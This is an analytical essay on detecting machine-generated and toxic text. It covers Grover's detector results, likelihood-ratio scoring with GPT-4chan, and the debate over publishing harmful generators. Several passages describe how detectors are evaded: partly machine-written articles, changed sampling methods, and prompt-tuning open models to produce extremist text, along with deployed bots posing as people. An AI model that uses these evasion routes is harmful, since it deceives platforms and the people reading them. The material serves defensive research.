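| FastText | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

The paper's summary compares 92% for Grover with 73% for the best other detector, although the highest figure for another detector on the largest generator's articles is 70.1%. Either way, the comparison is uneven, because the Grover detector that scored 92% has 1.5 billion parameters and none of the others has more than 355 million. At 355 million parameters, Grover's lead over GPT-2 on the largest generator's articles falls from 21.5 points to 9.4, so more than half of the 21.5-point lead comes from the detector's size. At 124 million, the lead is 3.6 points.

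The rest of the gap may not depend on Grover's own weights either. GPT-2 and Grover share an architecture, so at equal size the main difference is their training text. The team did adapt BERT to news, but BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, whereas Grover predicts each word only from those before it. The team did not test a Grover-like news model that another team had trained independently. If such a model had done nearly as well as Grover, a defender could have built the detector without the attacker's generator.

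### Where the sampling stops

Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's advantage to the way generators choose words. A language model gives every token some probability, including thousands that would make no sense in context. If a program drew tokens at random according to these probabilities, it would pick a bad one now and then. The text would then drift further from normal writing, because the model was trained only on human text, not on text containing its own mistakes.

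Programs usually prevent this by ruling out the least likely tokens. Grover uses nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold *p*, then draws only from those. With *p* = 0.96, every token in the article comes from the top 96% of the distribution.

People have no such limit. If 4% of a person's word choices fall outside the top 96%, the chance that an article of *n* tokens contains no such choice is 0.96ⁿ. That is about 1.7% for 100 tokens and roughly one in 700 million for 500. A detector that could identify the exact cut-off at each step would almost never mistake a long human article for a machine's.

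But the cut-off depends on the generator's own probabilities. Another model ranks the candidates somewhat differently, so the missing part of the distribution is harder to locate from its probabilities. The team's measurements are consistent with this explanation. Detection was hardest for thresholds between about 0.94 and 0.98, since a lower threshold leaves a larger gap and a higher one lets in more mistakes. The hardest threshold for BERT was considerably lower than for a Grover detector of the same size, which would be expected if the gap were harder to detect with BERT. This evidence is indirect, and Zellers and colleagues present the explanation as a possibility.

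An attacker also chooses the sampling method. A detector that relies on traces of one method may do worse when the attacker switches to another, even if the generator stays the same.

### When the exact generator is missing

A defender will rarely have 5,000 articles from the model an attacker is using. Zellers and colleagues simulated this shortage by keeping the total number of machine-written training articles at 5,000 but taking only a few from the largest Grover and the rest from a smaller one. With between 16 and 256 articles from the largest model, accuracy was about 78%. Without the smaller model's articles, it stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy approached 92% as the number of articles from the largest model rose towards 5,000.

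The improvement came from a weaker generator's output, which the generator's owner could publish without releasing the model. The result is therefore a good argument for sharing examples early, before defenders have collected many real attacks, but a weaker one for sharing weights. The detector also seems to have been the largest Grover model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well a defender without Grover would have done.

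After training on its own articles, Grover also recognised articles from the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on the finished detector without retraining it, and it scored 90%. So for complete articles, a detector built from a closely related generator was enough.

Articles written partly by a person and partly by a machine were a much bigger problem for the detector. Schuster and colleagues took the openings of *New York Times* articles and had a smaller GPT-2 continue them. The detector's accuracy was 51% when the machine had written a fifth of the text, and 37% when it had written a single sentence, about 1% of the text. In the single-sentence case, the detector caught only 1% of the extended articles. After further training on examples of this kind, the detector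 reached 95% accuracy in both cases. Recent examples of the attack mattered more here than having the generator, since Grover had written none of these articles.

Researchers still treat unfamiliar generators as a central problem. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a large comparison of detectors, has a stage that tests them on text from five open models, of 1.1 billion to 13 billion parameters, that were not used in their training. It also tests them on text rewritten to appear more human. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) proposes a way to make detectors depend less on the generators in their training data.

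The Grover approach has become harder for outside defenders to use. Attackers can now choose from many models, and defenders can't turn the strongest into detectors because those models aren't available for download. Their developers can build such detectors, and could offer them as a service without releasing the models.

### Written by a machine, but is it harmful?

Grover's detector identifies provenance, meaning whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Its training did not reward it for recognising falsehood. The sampling cut-off leaves the same trace in an accurate weather report as in an invented story about vaccines, and a lie written by a person lacks that trace. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that machines also write truthful news, usually from templates, and that their detector relies on patterns in word choice rather than evidence.

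Schuster and colleagues measured how much this matters. In one experiment, they gave Grover CNN articles and questions about them, and it answered each question in one sentence. Annotators threw out the nonsensical answers and marked the rest true or false. The researchers then trained the largest Grover detector to separate the false answers from the true ones. In another experiment, they reversed the meaning of some statements in *New York Times* articles by adding and deleting words such as "not". The table compares results on these tasks with results on tests of authorship. In each case, the detector was trained on examples of the task.

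| What the detector had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete articles by GPT-2 from human text | 94% |
| Articles with one machine-written sentence from human articles | 95% |
| Grover's answers from human answers | 83% |
| Grover's false answers from its true ones | 71% |
| Articles with 10 changed negations from the originals | 65% |
| Articles with two changed negations from the originals | 53% |

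Even the 71% overstates the detector's ability. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%, and a simple rule based only on the answer's length reached 56%, because longer answers were more likely to contain a mistake. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

Checking facts worked much better than studying style. One volunteer, who had the same information as the detector, reached an F1 of 0.68 on a sample of about 100 answers, close to the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. The size of the difference is uncertain because each condition had only one volunteer, but it is not surprising that looking things up helped.

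The harm in hate speech, unlike that in fake news, is often visible in the text itself, so a classifier can recognise a threat without outside evidence. But a classifier trained to detect machine-written text would flag a harmless post that someone had polished with a chatbot and pass an abusive one that a person wrote unaided. Provenance detection is useful for finding automated accounts or enforcing bans on machine-written posts, and a platform could combine it with a separate classifier for harm.

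### Comparing two probabilities

A toxic generator can in principle detect harm more directly. GPT-4chan is a version of GPT-J, a general-purpose model with 6 billion parameters. Its creator trained GPT-J further on more than 134.5 million posts spanning more than three years from 4chan's politics board, according to GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-4chan*, a catalogue page that reproduces part of the model's documentation. The documentation suggests detecting toxicity by comparing how likely a text is under each model, and mentions "promising zero-shot results", meaning results obtained without labelled examples.

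The comparison gives each text *x* a score:

score(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | toxic model) − log *p*(*x* | base model)

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The score is therefore a sum, with one term per token. A term is positive when the toxic model gives that token a higher probability than the base model does.

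The probabilities below are invented, the logarithms are natural, and each word counts as one token. To "bump" a forum thread is to move it back to the top of the page by posting in it.

| Text | Word | Toxic model | Base model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigrants are parasites" | immigrants | 0.004 | 0.001 | +1.39 |
| | are | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| | parasites | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +2.48 |
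| | Total | | | +3.87 |
| "bump this election thread" | bump | 0.002 | 0.00005 | +3.69 |
| | this | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.69 |
| | election | 0.003 | 0.001 | +1.10 |
| | thread | 0.30 | 0.05 | +1.79 |
| | Total | | | +7.27 |

The score does respond to hostility. If the insult's last word were "welcome", with a probability of 0.002 under the toxic model and 0.010 under the base model, the total would fall from 3.87 to −0.22. But the harmless forum message scores almost twice as high as the insult, because the toxic model has learned the forum's jargon and favourite topics along with its hatred. Dividing by the number of words doesn't fix this, since the message still averages 1.82 per word and the insult 1.29.

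The word "immigrants" also adds 1.39 to the score, regardless of what follows it. Classifiers trained on human-labelled posts often have the same bias. Conversely, a politely worded argument for excluding a minority might score below zero because formal prose is rare on 4chan.

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) explain when such effects cancel out. They trained a version of GPT-2 on film reviews, each starting with a code that marked it as positive or negative. The word "cinematic" is likely under both codes, so it has little effect on the comparison between the two probabilities, which mostly reflects sentiment. The equivalent for hate speech would be to compare hateful and harmless posts from the same forum. "Bump" would then be about equally likely under both models and would barely affect the score.

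But somebody would have to label the forum's posts first, and those labels could train an ordinary classifier. GPT-4chan's method avoids labelling by using a general-purpose model as the comparison, so it can't separate hate from other habits of 4chan users.

The rarity of hateful posts makes detection harder still. Suppose the two models did represent hateful and harmless posts perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a post is hateful would equal its score plus the log odds for a random post. At the 0.7% rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, the log odds for a random post are about −4.95, so a post with a score of 3.87 would have a 25% chance of being hateful. An operator who wanted most flags to be correct would therefore need a higher threshold.

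### What tests exist

Boing Boing quoted the claim about GPT-4chan in June 2022, within days of the controversy. The quoted text includes no figures and doesn't specify the test data or a rival classifier, and there seems to be no published test of this pair of models. The formal evaluation that came with GPT-4chan used a general suite of language tasks. The Gradient reported that the model's creator, Yannic Kilcher, emphasised its score on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that each have one most truthful answer. A good score on TruthfulQA is not evidence that the model can detect toxicity.

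The closest published experiment used a much simpler model. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) wanted to remove adult and harmful pages from a huge collection of web text. They trained a language model based on counts of short word sequences, using 23,702 pages that the collection's makers had tagged as adult content. They then flagged pages with low perplexity, a measure that falls as a text becomes more probable under the model, without subtracting a base model's score.

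On the researchers' own test set, the method reached an F1 of 99%. But the harmful pages in that set came from the web collection and the harmless ones from other sources, including Wikipedia and company emails, so the model could do well by recognising the source. The researchers then ran it on two new samples of about 119,000 web pages each. It flagged all 28 pages that already had the adult tag in the sample from a file that had supplied some of the training pages, but 4 of 31 in the sample from a file that had supplied none. (The paper's columns for false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its written explanation.) The model also flagged about 1,200 untagged pages in each sample, and the researchers don't report checking how many were harmful.

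The ordinary classifiers in the same study did badly on web pages too. Two trained on tweets flagged 75% and 79% of all pages, and one trained on web pages and other documents flagged 65%. The likelihood method flagged 1%, which is far more plausible, but it may still have flagged the wrong pages. It was also trained on much more harmful text. When it was trained on only 2,634 harmful pages, its best F1 was 78%, whereas the classifier trained on 3,292 harmful pages and a similar number of harmless ones scored 91% on similar data.

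The reverse method, which trains a model on clean text and removes any text to which it assigns low probability, has a different weakness. *What's in the Box?* (2021) tried this on a sample of the web, with a model trained on a high-quality source such as Wikipedia. The filter caught many sexual pages but missed much of the hate speech that other methods flagged, possibly because hateful pages are often written in fluent, ordinary prose.

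### Experts and anti-experts

Researchers have used toxic models more widely to clean up text than to classify it. In *DExperts* (2021), a base model writes the text while an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text adjust its choices. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, gives the rule for each next token as:

log *P* = log *P*(base) + α [log *P*(expert) − log *P*(anti-expert)] + constant

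α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term in brackets is a likelihood comparison with the sign reversed, so tokens that are more probable under the toxic model become less likely. One version of *DExperts* uses the base model in place of a separate expert, which is the same pairing as GPT-4chan and GPT-J. But these experiments measure how toxic the generated text is, so they don't show how accurately the comparison would classify human posts.

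In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) come closer to detection. They trained one model on a million non-toxic comments and another on 100,000 openly toxic ones. To rewrite a toxic sentence, their program hides each word in turn and compares the two models' predictions for the gap. If the predictions differ strongly, it flags the word as possibly toxic and looks for a replacement.

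This worked on some subtle cases. In a sentence with a veiled reference to slavery, the program picked out "cotton", which two rival methods left in place. On three datasets, Google's Perspective classifier gave the program's rewrites lower average toxicity scores than the rivals' rewrites. The lead over the better rival was small, at 0.141 against 0.148 on a collection of everyday slights. Human judges saw a larger difference, rating the program's rewrites less toxic about twice as often as the reverse.

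So a comparison of two models can find hostility that contains no slurs, even when the toxic model learned from openly abusive comments. But every sentence in the tests was already known to be offensive, so the program never had to classify sentences as toxic or harmless, and Hallinan and colleagues had no reason to count how many harmless ones it would have marked. Its two models also learned from the same collection of comments, unlike GPT-4chan and GPT-J.

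### Against ordinary classifiers

The best evidence for a direct comparison with ordinary classifiers comes from models that learn both classes from one labelled dataset. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a language model on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Each comment began with a marker for its label. To classify a new comment, the program computes the comment's probability after each marker and picks the label that makes the comment more likely.

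The researchers trained a model with the same architecture and number of parameters to predict the label directly. They measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as toxic comments that mention Black people, where a classifier's shortcuts are most likely to fail.

| What the model learned to predict | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
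| The comment, and then its label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Comparing likelihoods made the classifier much worse on average but much better on the hardest group. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary classifier learns little more from an example once a shortcut gives the right label, whereas a model that must predict every word has to keep learning from the whole comment. That would be valuable for detecting hate speech, where shortcuts such as group names cause many errors.

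The likelihood method has a smaller advantage over a stronger baseline. An ordinary classifier with a different architecture, trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, reached 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% on average. The likelihood method scored only about 3 points higher on the worst group, and 10 points lower on average. All these models were also trained from scratch, without the general language training that most real classifiers have.

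The amount of labelled data also matters. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on nine datasets, including the Davidson hate speech tweets. Among the largest models, classifiers that compared likelihoods did better than ordinary classifiers when there were few labelled examples. Their lead shrank as the data grew, and with full datasets the ones that predict text from left to right, as GPT-4chan does, fell behind. They were also less robust to missing words, with F1 dropping by 10% once about 38% of the words were gone, whereas ordinary classifiers could lose 51% before dropping as far. With very small models, the likelihood method barely worked.

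Krause and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that such classifiers are generally weaker when there is plenty of data. They therefore trained their models partly to predict the label directly, which made the models better at classification but worse at predicting text. A generator tuned only to write like a forum does not get this improvement in classification.

The likelihood method may therefore suit a developer who has only a few hundred labelled examples, or one whose main concern is shortcuts. Neither study supports preferring a published toxic model, since the researchers trained both of the models they compared on ordinary labelled datasets. The GPT-4chan version also takes a lot of compute to run, because every post goes through two models of 6 billion parameters each, many times the size of BERT.

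An ordinary chatbot's weights can also be useful for detection. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used the scores that a safety-trained chatbot gives to each possible first token of its reply. A harmful request probably raises the scores of words that open a refusal, even when the chatbot goes on to answer. A simple classifier that combined these scores detected toxic requests better than the leading detectors of the time. The chatbot computes the scores anyway, so detection adds almost no computation, as with the probe in Anthropic's later safeguard. The method requires a model that has learned to refuse, so a generator trained to be toxic would be the wrong choice.

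## Arguments for publishing a harmful generator, and the replies

Most of the arguments for publishing a harmful generator come up in the case of Grover or GPT-4chan. Because Grover was good at recognising its own articles, Zellers and colleagues argued that keeping such generators private would leave defenders with "little recourse" against attacks. Three years later, Yannic Kilcher put GPT-4chan online for anyone to download, with documentation that listed toxicity detection among its possible uses. Many of the arguments show only that someone besides the developer should have the model, which a developer can arrange without releasing it to everyone.

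### Who got Grover

Rowan Zellers, then a PhD student at the University of Washington, made a well-known case for releasing a harmful generator in his 2019 essay *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. But his team's own release was only partly open. The team published the code and the weights of the two smaller models, while researchers who wanted the largest one had to apply and have their information checked. More than 30 research teams had received it by the time he wrote.

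Zellers was partly reacting to OpenAI, which had announced GPT-2 that February and held back the full model as too dangerous. He complained that journalists got a demonstration of the best version while researchers working on defences got a weaker one. He argued that Grover was not very dangerous yet, that attackers could cheaply build their own version, and that researchers needed the weights to work on defences.

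Zellers argued that the danger was limited because neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write a full-length article as well as a person, and because people and machines spot mistakes more easily in long texts that draw on a lot of knowledge. A propagandist also needs articles that stay on message, with a suitable headline, date and list of authors. Zellers expected that directing a generator to produce such articles would take extensive human labour.

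The paper by Zellers's own team is less reassuring. Readers trusted propaganda slightly more after Grover had rewritten it. In one of the paper's examples, the user supplies only a website, a date and a headline, and Grover generates the article, an author's name and then a better headline. Somebody would still have to pick out the usable articles, but that is much less work than writing them. Zellers also described the danger as limited "at present", so his argument applies only to the models of 2019. It gets weaker as generators improve, so it can't justify a general policy of publishing them.

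### The cost of building another one

According to the paper, training the largest Grover cost $25,000, for 256 processor cores running for two weeks at $0.30 per core-hour. Collecting the news articles cost another $10,000. In the essay, Zellers gives the training cost as $35,000, which is apparently the sum of the two. Neither figure includes the researchers' time.

For a government or a well-funded propaganda operation, $35,000 is a trivial amount. Zellers thought that such an attacker would probably train a larger model and ignore his. This is a good reason to doubt that secrecy would stop the most capable attackers, but it doesn't apply to people with less money and skill. Someone who wants to harass a local politician won't spend $35,000 or learn to run a two-week training job, and with a free download they don't have to.

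Cheap replication also weakens the claim that defenders need a published model, because a social media company can afford $35,000 for a detector. University groups with small budgets have more to gain from downloading a model, and Zellers's application process served them.

### Weights for researchers or weights for everyone

Zellers's third argument is the strongest. Computer security researchers study attacks by building realistic versions of them, and he thought the largest Grover was the most realistic version of machine-written fake news then available. Other researchers might want to change how it chooses words, adapt it to a new subject or retrain it as a detector. He considered letting them query the model without seeing its weights, but thought this would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of the research.

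Later work supports Zellers on the need for outside access. Schuster and colleagues, who were not on the Grover team, experimented with its largest model and found that the detector missed almost all articles in which a machine had written a single sentence. A developer testing its own defence might not look as hard for such a weakness. But the argument only shows that independent researchers need the weights, and the 30 teams that applied successfully could do everything Zellers describes.

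He had other complaints about the application process. Checking applicants took a lot of time, and his team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way", so another group with a more powerful model might choose different ones. He suggested that researchers could examine code from a smaller model when a paper was submitted, and that reviewers could then vote on whether to release the full one. He also wanted the field to discourage people from releasing an attack before there was a defence against it.

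### GPT-4chan in June 2022

GPT-4chan didn't meet that last condition. Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, fine-tuned GPT-J on *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), a public dataset of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) reproduces part of the model's documentation, which suggests using the model to study anonymous communities or detect toxicity. The release didn't include a finished detector.

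Before publishing the model, Kilcher used it to run bots on /pol/. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board. Users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was writing the posts. Empty posts eventually revealed that they came from bots. The bots had learned from posts that contained a picture and no text, but they couldn't post pictures.

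On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the project, code for running the model on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He put the weights on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, but did not release the code for the bots.

According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. It first decided to keep the model online as long as the documentation carried clear warnings and visitors couldn't generate text in their browsers. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, defended this decision three days after the upload, in KCramer's discussion *Decision to Post* on the model's page. He thought the model could help researchers examine parts of the web that already end up in the training data of large models, and perhaps find ways to remove them.

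Another participant replied that the main risk came from people who had the weights, because they could generate posts automatically, in far greater numbers than anyone would by hand in a browser. Hugging Face's conditions had blocked use in the browser but still allowed people to download the weights. The next day the company rushed out a feature for restricting access, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether.

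By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, as Andrey Kurenkov reported in The Gradient (2022). Kurenkov thought it clear that these weren't academics planning to do research, but he had no breakdown of who they were. Several people had posted copies elsewhere, so the model was still available after its removal, though harder to find.

Kilcher deserves some credit for contacting Hugging Face before the release. The feature for restricting access wasn't ready then, and an employee later said that the company should probably have asked him to wait. But Kilcher didn't need the feature to restrict access. He had told researchers to contact him if they wanted the bots' conversation logs, and Kurenkov notes that he could have handled requests for the weights in the same way.

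### Training, deploying and publishing

Much of the debate ran together three separate acts, each with its own defence.

| Act | What Kilcher did | His defence | Critics' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/ | The results exposed a flaw in a benchmark | Most of the leading critics accepted that this could be legitimate |
| Deploying | Ran bots that posed as people | It was a prank, and it didn't hurt anyone on /pol/ | It was an experiment on people without their consent |
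| Publishing | Let anyone download the weights | Others could check his results, and existing models could do the same harm | Misuse was foreseeable, and he could have restricted access |

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical researcher and one of the most prominent critics, wrote that there was nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan posts and testing it. She objected to the bots because they had exposed people, probably including teenagers, to hateful text without their knowledge. On Hugging Face, her main concern was that anyone could download the model. She wanted applicants to register and describe their research, as researchers do for sensitive medical data.

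On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated the statement "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". It had 360 signatories by 5 July, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to build a model from toxic text, such as studying or detecting online abuse, but they condemned Kilcher for using the model to post more than 30,000 messages without disclosing that a machine had written them. The signatories included Antonis Papasavva, the first author of the dataset that Kilcher used, and Bertie Vidgen, who had led the work on DynaHate.

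Vee describes the statement as a censure of the model's release, but it mentions the release only in passing and bases its judgment on the bots. It is therefore weak evidence that the field opposed publishing toxic models. It doesn't endorse publishing them either, since an argument for training a model doesn't justify releasing it.

Vee also asks who the "AI community" in the statement was meant to be. A few hundred people, mostly at universities and technology companies, were setting a standard for thousands or even millions of hobbyists who had never agreed to it. Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had to approve his experiment. Vee wonders whether the people who published the 4chan dataset and the original language model share some responsibility. Norms among researchers may influence universities and large platforms, but they can't stop an individual who has the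 dataset and the model.

### Harm that nobody can trace

Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm from GPT-4chan that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words could not have caused. This request combines two defences, that the model had caused no harm and that it made no new harm possible.

The first defence was weak when only a few days had passed since the release. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, AI Incident Database, 2022). Kurenkov compared Kilcher to someone who releases a toolkit for spreading malware and then points out that nobody has reported an attack yet.

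Another critic compared the model to air pollution, because doctors can't trace a particular case of lung cancer to a particular polluter. Direct evidence of harm from the model may never appear, since someone who receives an abusive message can't know that GPT-4chan wrote it. For the same reason, critics can argue that harm was likely but can't say how much there was. Kilcher's claim that nobody on /pol/ was hurt doesn't settle whether the model caused harm, because it concerns only his own bots on a forum where people expect abuse, and other people could use the weights anywhere.

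The critics worried most about scale. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, noted that one person had posted 30,000 comments in a few days, and asked what a coordinated team could do. Kilcher replied that the model was very hard to aim at a target and usually went wrong in odd ways. He also thought that logins and other barriers would keep bots like his off most websites.

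Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who had opened the discussion on Hugging Face, tried the model four times with harmless tweets as prompts. Three attempts went badly wrong. One produced a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a rate, but they fit both sides' descriptions of the model as abusive without being asked and hard to steer. Such a model would be better suited to flooding a forum with abuse than to targeting a particular person. It would also be an awkward source of training data, since generated examples are most useful when developers can request the groups and kinds of hate that their existing data lacks.

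### If existing models are good enough

Kilcher's second defence is stronger than his first. Govers (2022), in *Prompt-GAN*, tested whether an attacker could get extremist text from GPT-2 and a similar open model, GPT-Neo, without changing the models' weights. He tuned the prompts instead and produced realistic hate speech with about half the memory and computing time that fine-tuning needs. Gorwa and Veale also acknowledge that people with the right skills can build harmful systems from general-purpose models.

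Kurenkov replied that GPT-4chan still saved an attacker work, because Kilcher had already tuned it to produce hateful text and supplied the code to run it. Kilcher admitted that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted it was significant, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Publishing the weights saves defenders much the same effort as it saves attackers. If GPT-J and a public dataset are good enough for an attacker, they are also good enough for a researcher who wants to train a classifier. A publisher can't consistently say that the weights are harmless because anyone could reproduce them and valuable because defenders couldn't. Publication may even help attackers more, because researchers who work on hate speech detection usually know how to fine-tune a language model, whereas many would-be harassers don't.

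Another weakness in the case for GPT-4chan as a source of training examples is that researchers already have real posts from the board. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* provides 134.5 million of them, including many that 4chan has permanently deleted, each with a toxicity score. People could not have labelled that many posts, so the scores must be automatic, and a developer would need to check a sample. But real posts don't have the faults of machine-written ones, and it is hard to see why a developer with so many would need a model to generate imitations.

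Researchers need the original weights to check claims about that particular model. Kilcher gave this as his reason for publishing GPT-4chan's weights, since the model had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Vee considers the result a legitimate contribution to research, because a good truthfulness score for such a model casts doubt on the test. Kurenkov was less impressed because all of these models score below random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so GPT-4chan could have scored higher by forgetting some misconceptions and answering more randomly.

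The result may not have been a general effect of training on 4chan. To make *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs later trained Qwen 2.5, a newer open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same collection of posts, and its score on a version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5. The base models differ, so Kilcher's figure could still be right, but the comparison shows that other people could investigate his broader claim using the public dataset and without his weights. One or two independent evaluators with access would have been enough to check the figure itself.

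### Four studies without a released generator

Kurenkov accepted that a hate speech generator can be useful for research, and listed four earlier studies as evidence: *Augment to Prevent*, on enlarging datasets of short texts; the first paper by Wullach and colleagues; Cao and Lee's HateGAN; and ToxiGen, which used GPT-3. All four used a generator to help with detection. They published methods and results, and ToxiGen also published a dataset, but none released a model trained to write hate speech.

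Kurenkov conceded that the published methods could also help someone build a harmful bot, and that GPT-4chan might save researchers time. The four studies don't prove that secrecy has no drawbacks, because anyone who wants to check a result has to rebuild the generator first. But Casula and Tonelli managed to train their own GPT-2 generators, and came to a much less favourable conclusion about the method than Wullach and colleagues had. Govers also built his own generator, and reports that its text raised the F1 of hate speech classifiers by up to 10.1%.

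Not all researchers kept their generators private, however. *DExperts*, which Kurenkov's list leaves out, published its toxic "anti-expert" a year before GPT-4chan. The paper is about making generated text less toxic, not about detecting toxic text.

### What people did with the released models

The *DExperts* anti-expert is a toxic model with a defensive use. Using it alone to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.527 to 0.352, while generating text directly from a non-toxic expert lowered it only to 0.485. The steered text was less fluent, and its perplexity under a larger model roughly doubled, from about 25 to 52.

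Other researchers have used the published weights. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, the 2026 replication, used a small version of the anti-expert unchanged. This saved the researchers from training their own and kept their experiment closer to the original. They could have trained a similar model, though, because the anti-expert's training data came from a public collection of comments. They used the anti-expert to make generated text less toxic, so its success isn't evidence that training a classifier requires one.

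No published classifier appears to depend on the GPT-4chan weights, but that doesn't prove they were useless. A company could have used a copy privately, and Hugging Face withdrew the model so quickly that researchers had little time to adopt it openly. The controversy may have deterred others. However, copies remained available to anyone determined to use them, and the clearest later evidence that 4chan text can help with detection comes from the original posts rather than the model.

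*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, adding different amounts of 4chan text while keeping the amount of clean text the same. The added text made the model better at detecting toxicity on ToxiGen and did no immediate damage to its general knowledge. ToxiGen is machine-written, so the benefit on human posts could be smaller. Each training run took less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many university groups could afford to rent. The experiment did not require a toxic generator because the toxic data came from 4chan.

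People have continued to publish 4chan models and describe them as research tools. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer v2ray announced models with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on boards other than /pol/. The announcement restricts them to research and suggests using them to analyse 4chan, but it also says that getting instant replies from an imitation of the site is fun. It doesn't mention a classifier or any test of toxicity detection. When anyone can download a model, a "research only" restriction depends entirely on downloaders being honest about how they'll use it.

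frzr-labs is stricter with Yotsuba. It gives the weights only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose credentials it can verify, and it forbids them to show the output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it. But it also runs a public website where people can try the model. This is the reverse of Hugging Face's first decision about GPT-4chan, which blocked the demonstration and allowed the download. Yotsuba's arrangement makes more sense if the main danger is automated posting, as long as the website limits how much text each visitor can generate. The model's page reports results on 14 benchmarks, and none of them measures how well it detects toxic text.

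Models published without refusals have a better record of defensive use than models trained on hate. The WildGuard team took some of its harmful replies from three versions of Dolphin, and Ilin and colleagues used another version to write difficult examples for their classifier. Publication helped both teams, because neither had a helpful-only model from a large laboratory. But neither tested whether an ordinary model could have done the job. Pletenev and colleagues instead altered five ordinary open models themselves. Defenders who can do this don't need anyone to publish an altered model, but others might.

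## What defenders can be given instead of the generator

A team that keeps a harmful generator private can still release the generator's output, the classifier trained on that output, or the instructions for producing more. It can also let selected people use the generator.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels:

1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system.
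2. **Staged:** the developer releases the system in steps and studies misuse between them.
3. **Hosted:** people use the model through a website or app that the developer runs.
4. **API:** other programs can send requests to the model, and customers may be able to fine-tune it.
5. **Downloadable:** people get the weights, but not every other component, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open:** the weights, data, code and documentation are all public.

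A developer can give hosted, API or downloadable access to everyone or only to approved applicants. Solaiman worked for Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models, but she describes drawbacks to both openness and restriction. More openness makes research and audits easier but misuse harder to control.

Her levels describe a single system, but a safety project has at least two, the generator and the classifier. A developer can keep the generator fully closed and make the classifier fully open. The table compares the main options.

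| Item | A defender can | A defender can't | An attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated dataset | Train and test classifiers, check labels | Ask for missing groups or newer styles | Ready-made text, and material for training a generator |
| Trained classifier | Use it at once or adapt it | See what it learned from | Unlimited private practice at evading it |
| Written rules and recipe | Make fresh data with another model | Reproduce the original data exactly | A list of what the classifier blocks, and a reusable method |
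| Query access to the generator | Order examples of a particular kind | Retrain or inspect the model | Text in limited amounts, if the provider doesn't notice |
| Gated weights | Retrain and inspect the model, if approved | Pass the model on to others | Nothing, unless a copy leaks |
| Open weights | Retrain, inspect and share the model | Stop attackers from using it | Unlimited text, with no way to withdraw the model |

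### GPT-2's samples came before its weights

In 2019, OpenAI shared output from its largest GPT-2 model before releasing the model itself. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February, text samples from all four in May, and the largest version in November. Outside researchers could therefore train detectors on the largest model's text about six months before they could download the model.

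The GPT-2 detectors are a test of whether samples can replace weights, although GPT-2 was not built to be harmful and the detectors had to recognise machine authorship rather than harm. Solaiman and colleagues used the largest model's own probabilities to detect text generated by choosing each token from the 40 most likely candidates, with accuracy between 83% and 85%. A simple classifier trained only on samples, using counts of words and word pairs, scored between 93% and 97% on the same kind of text.

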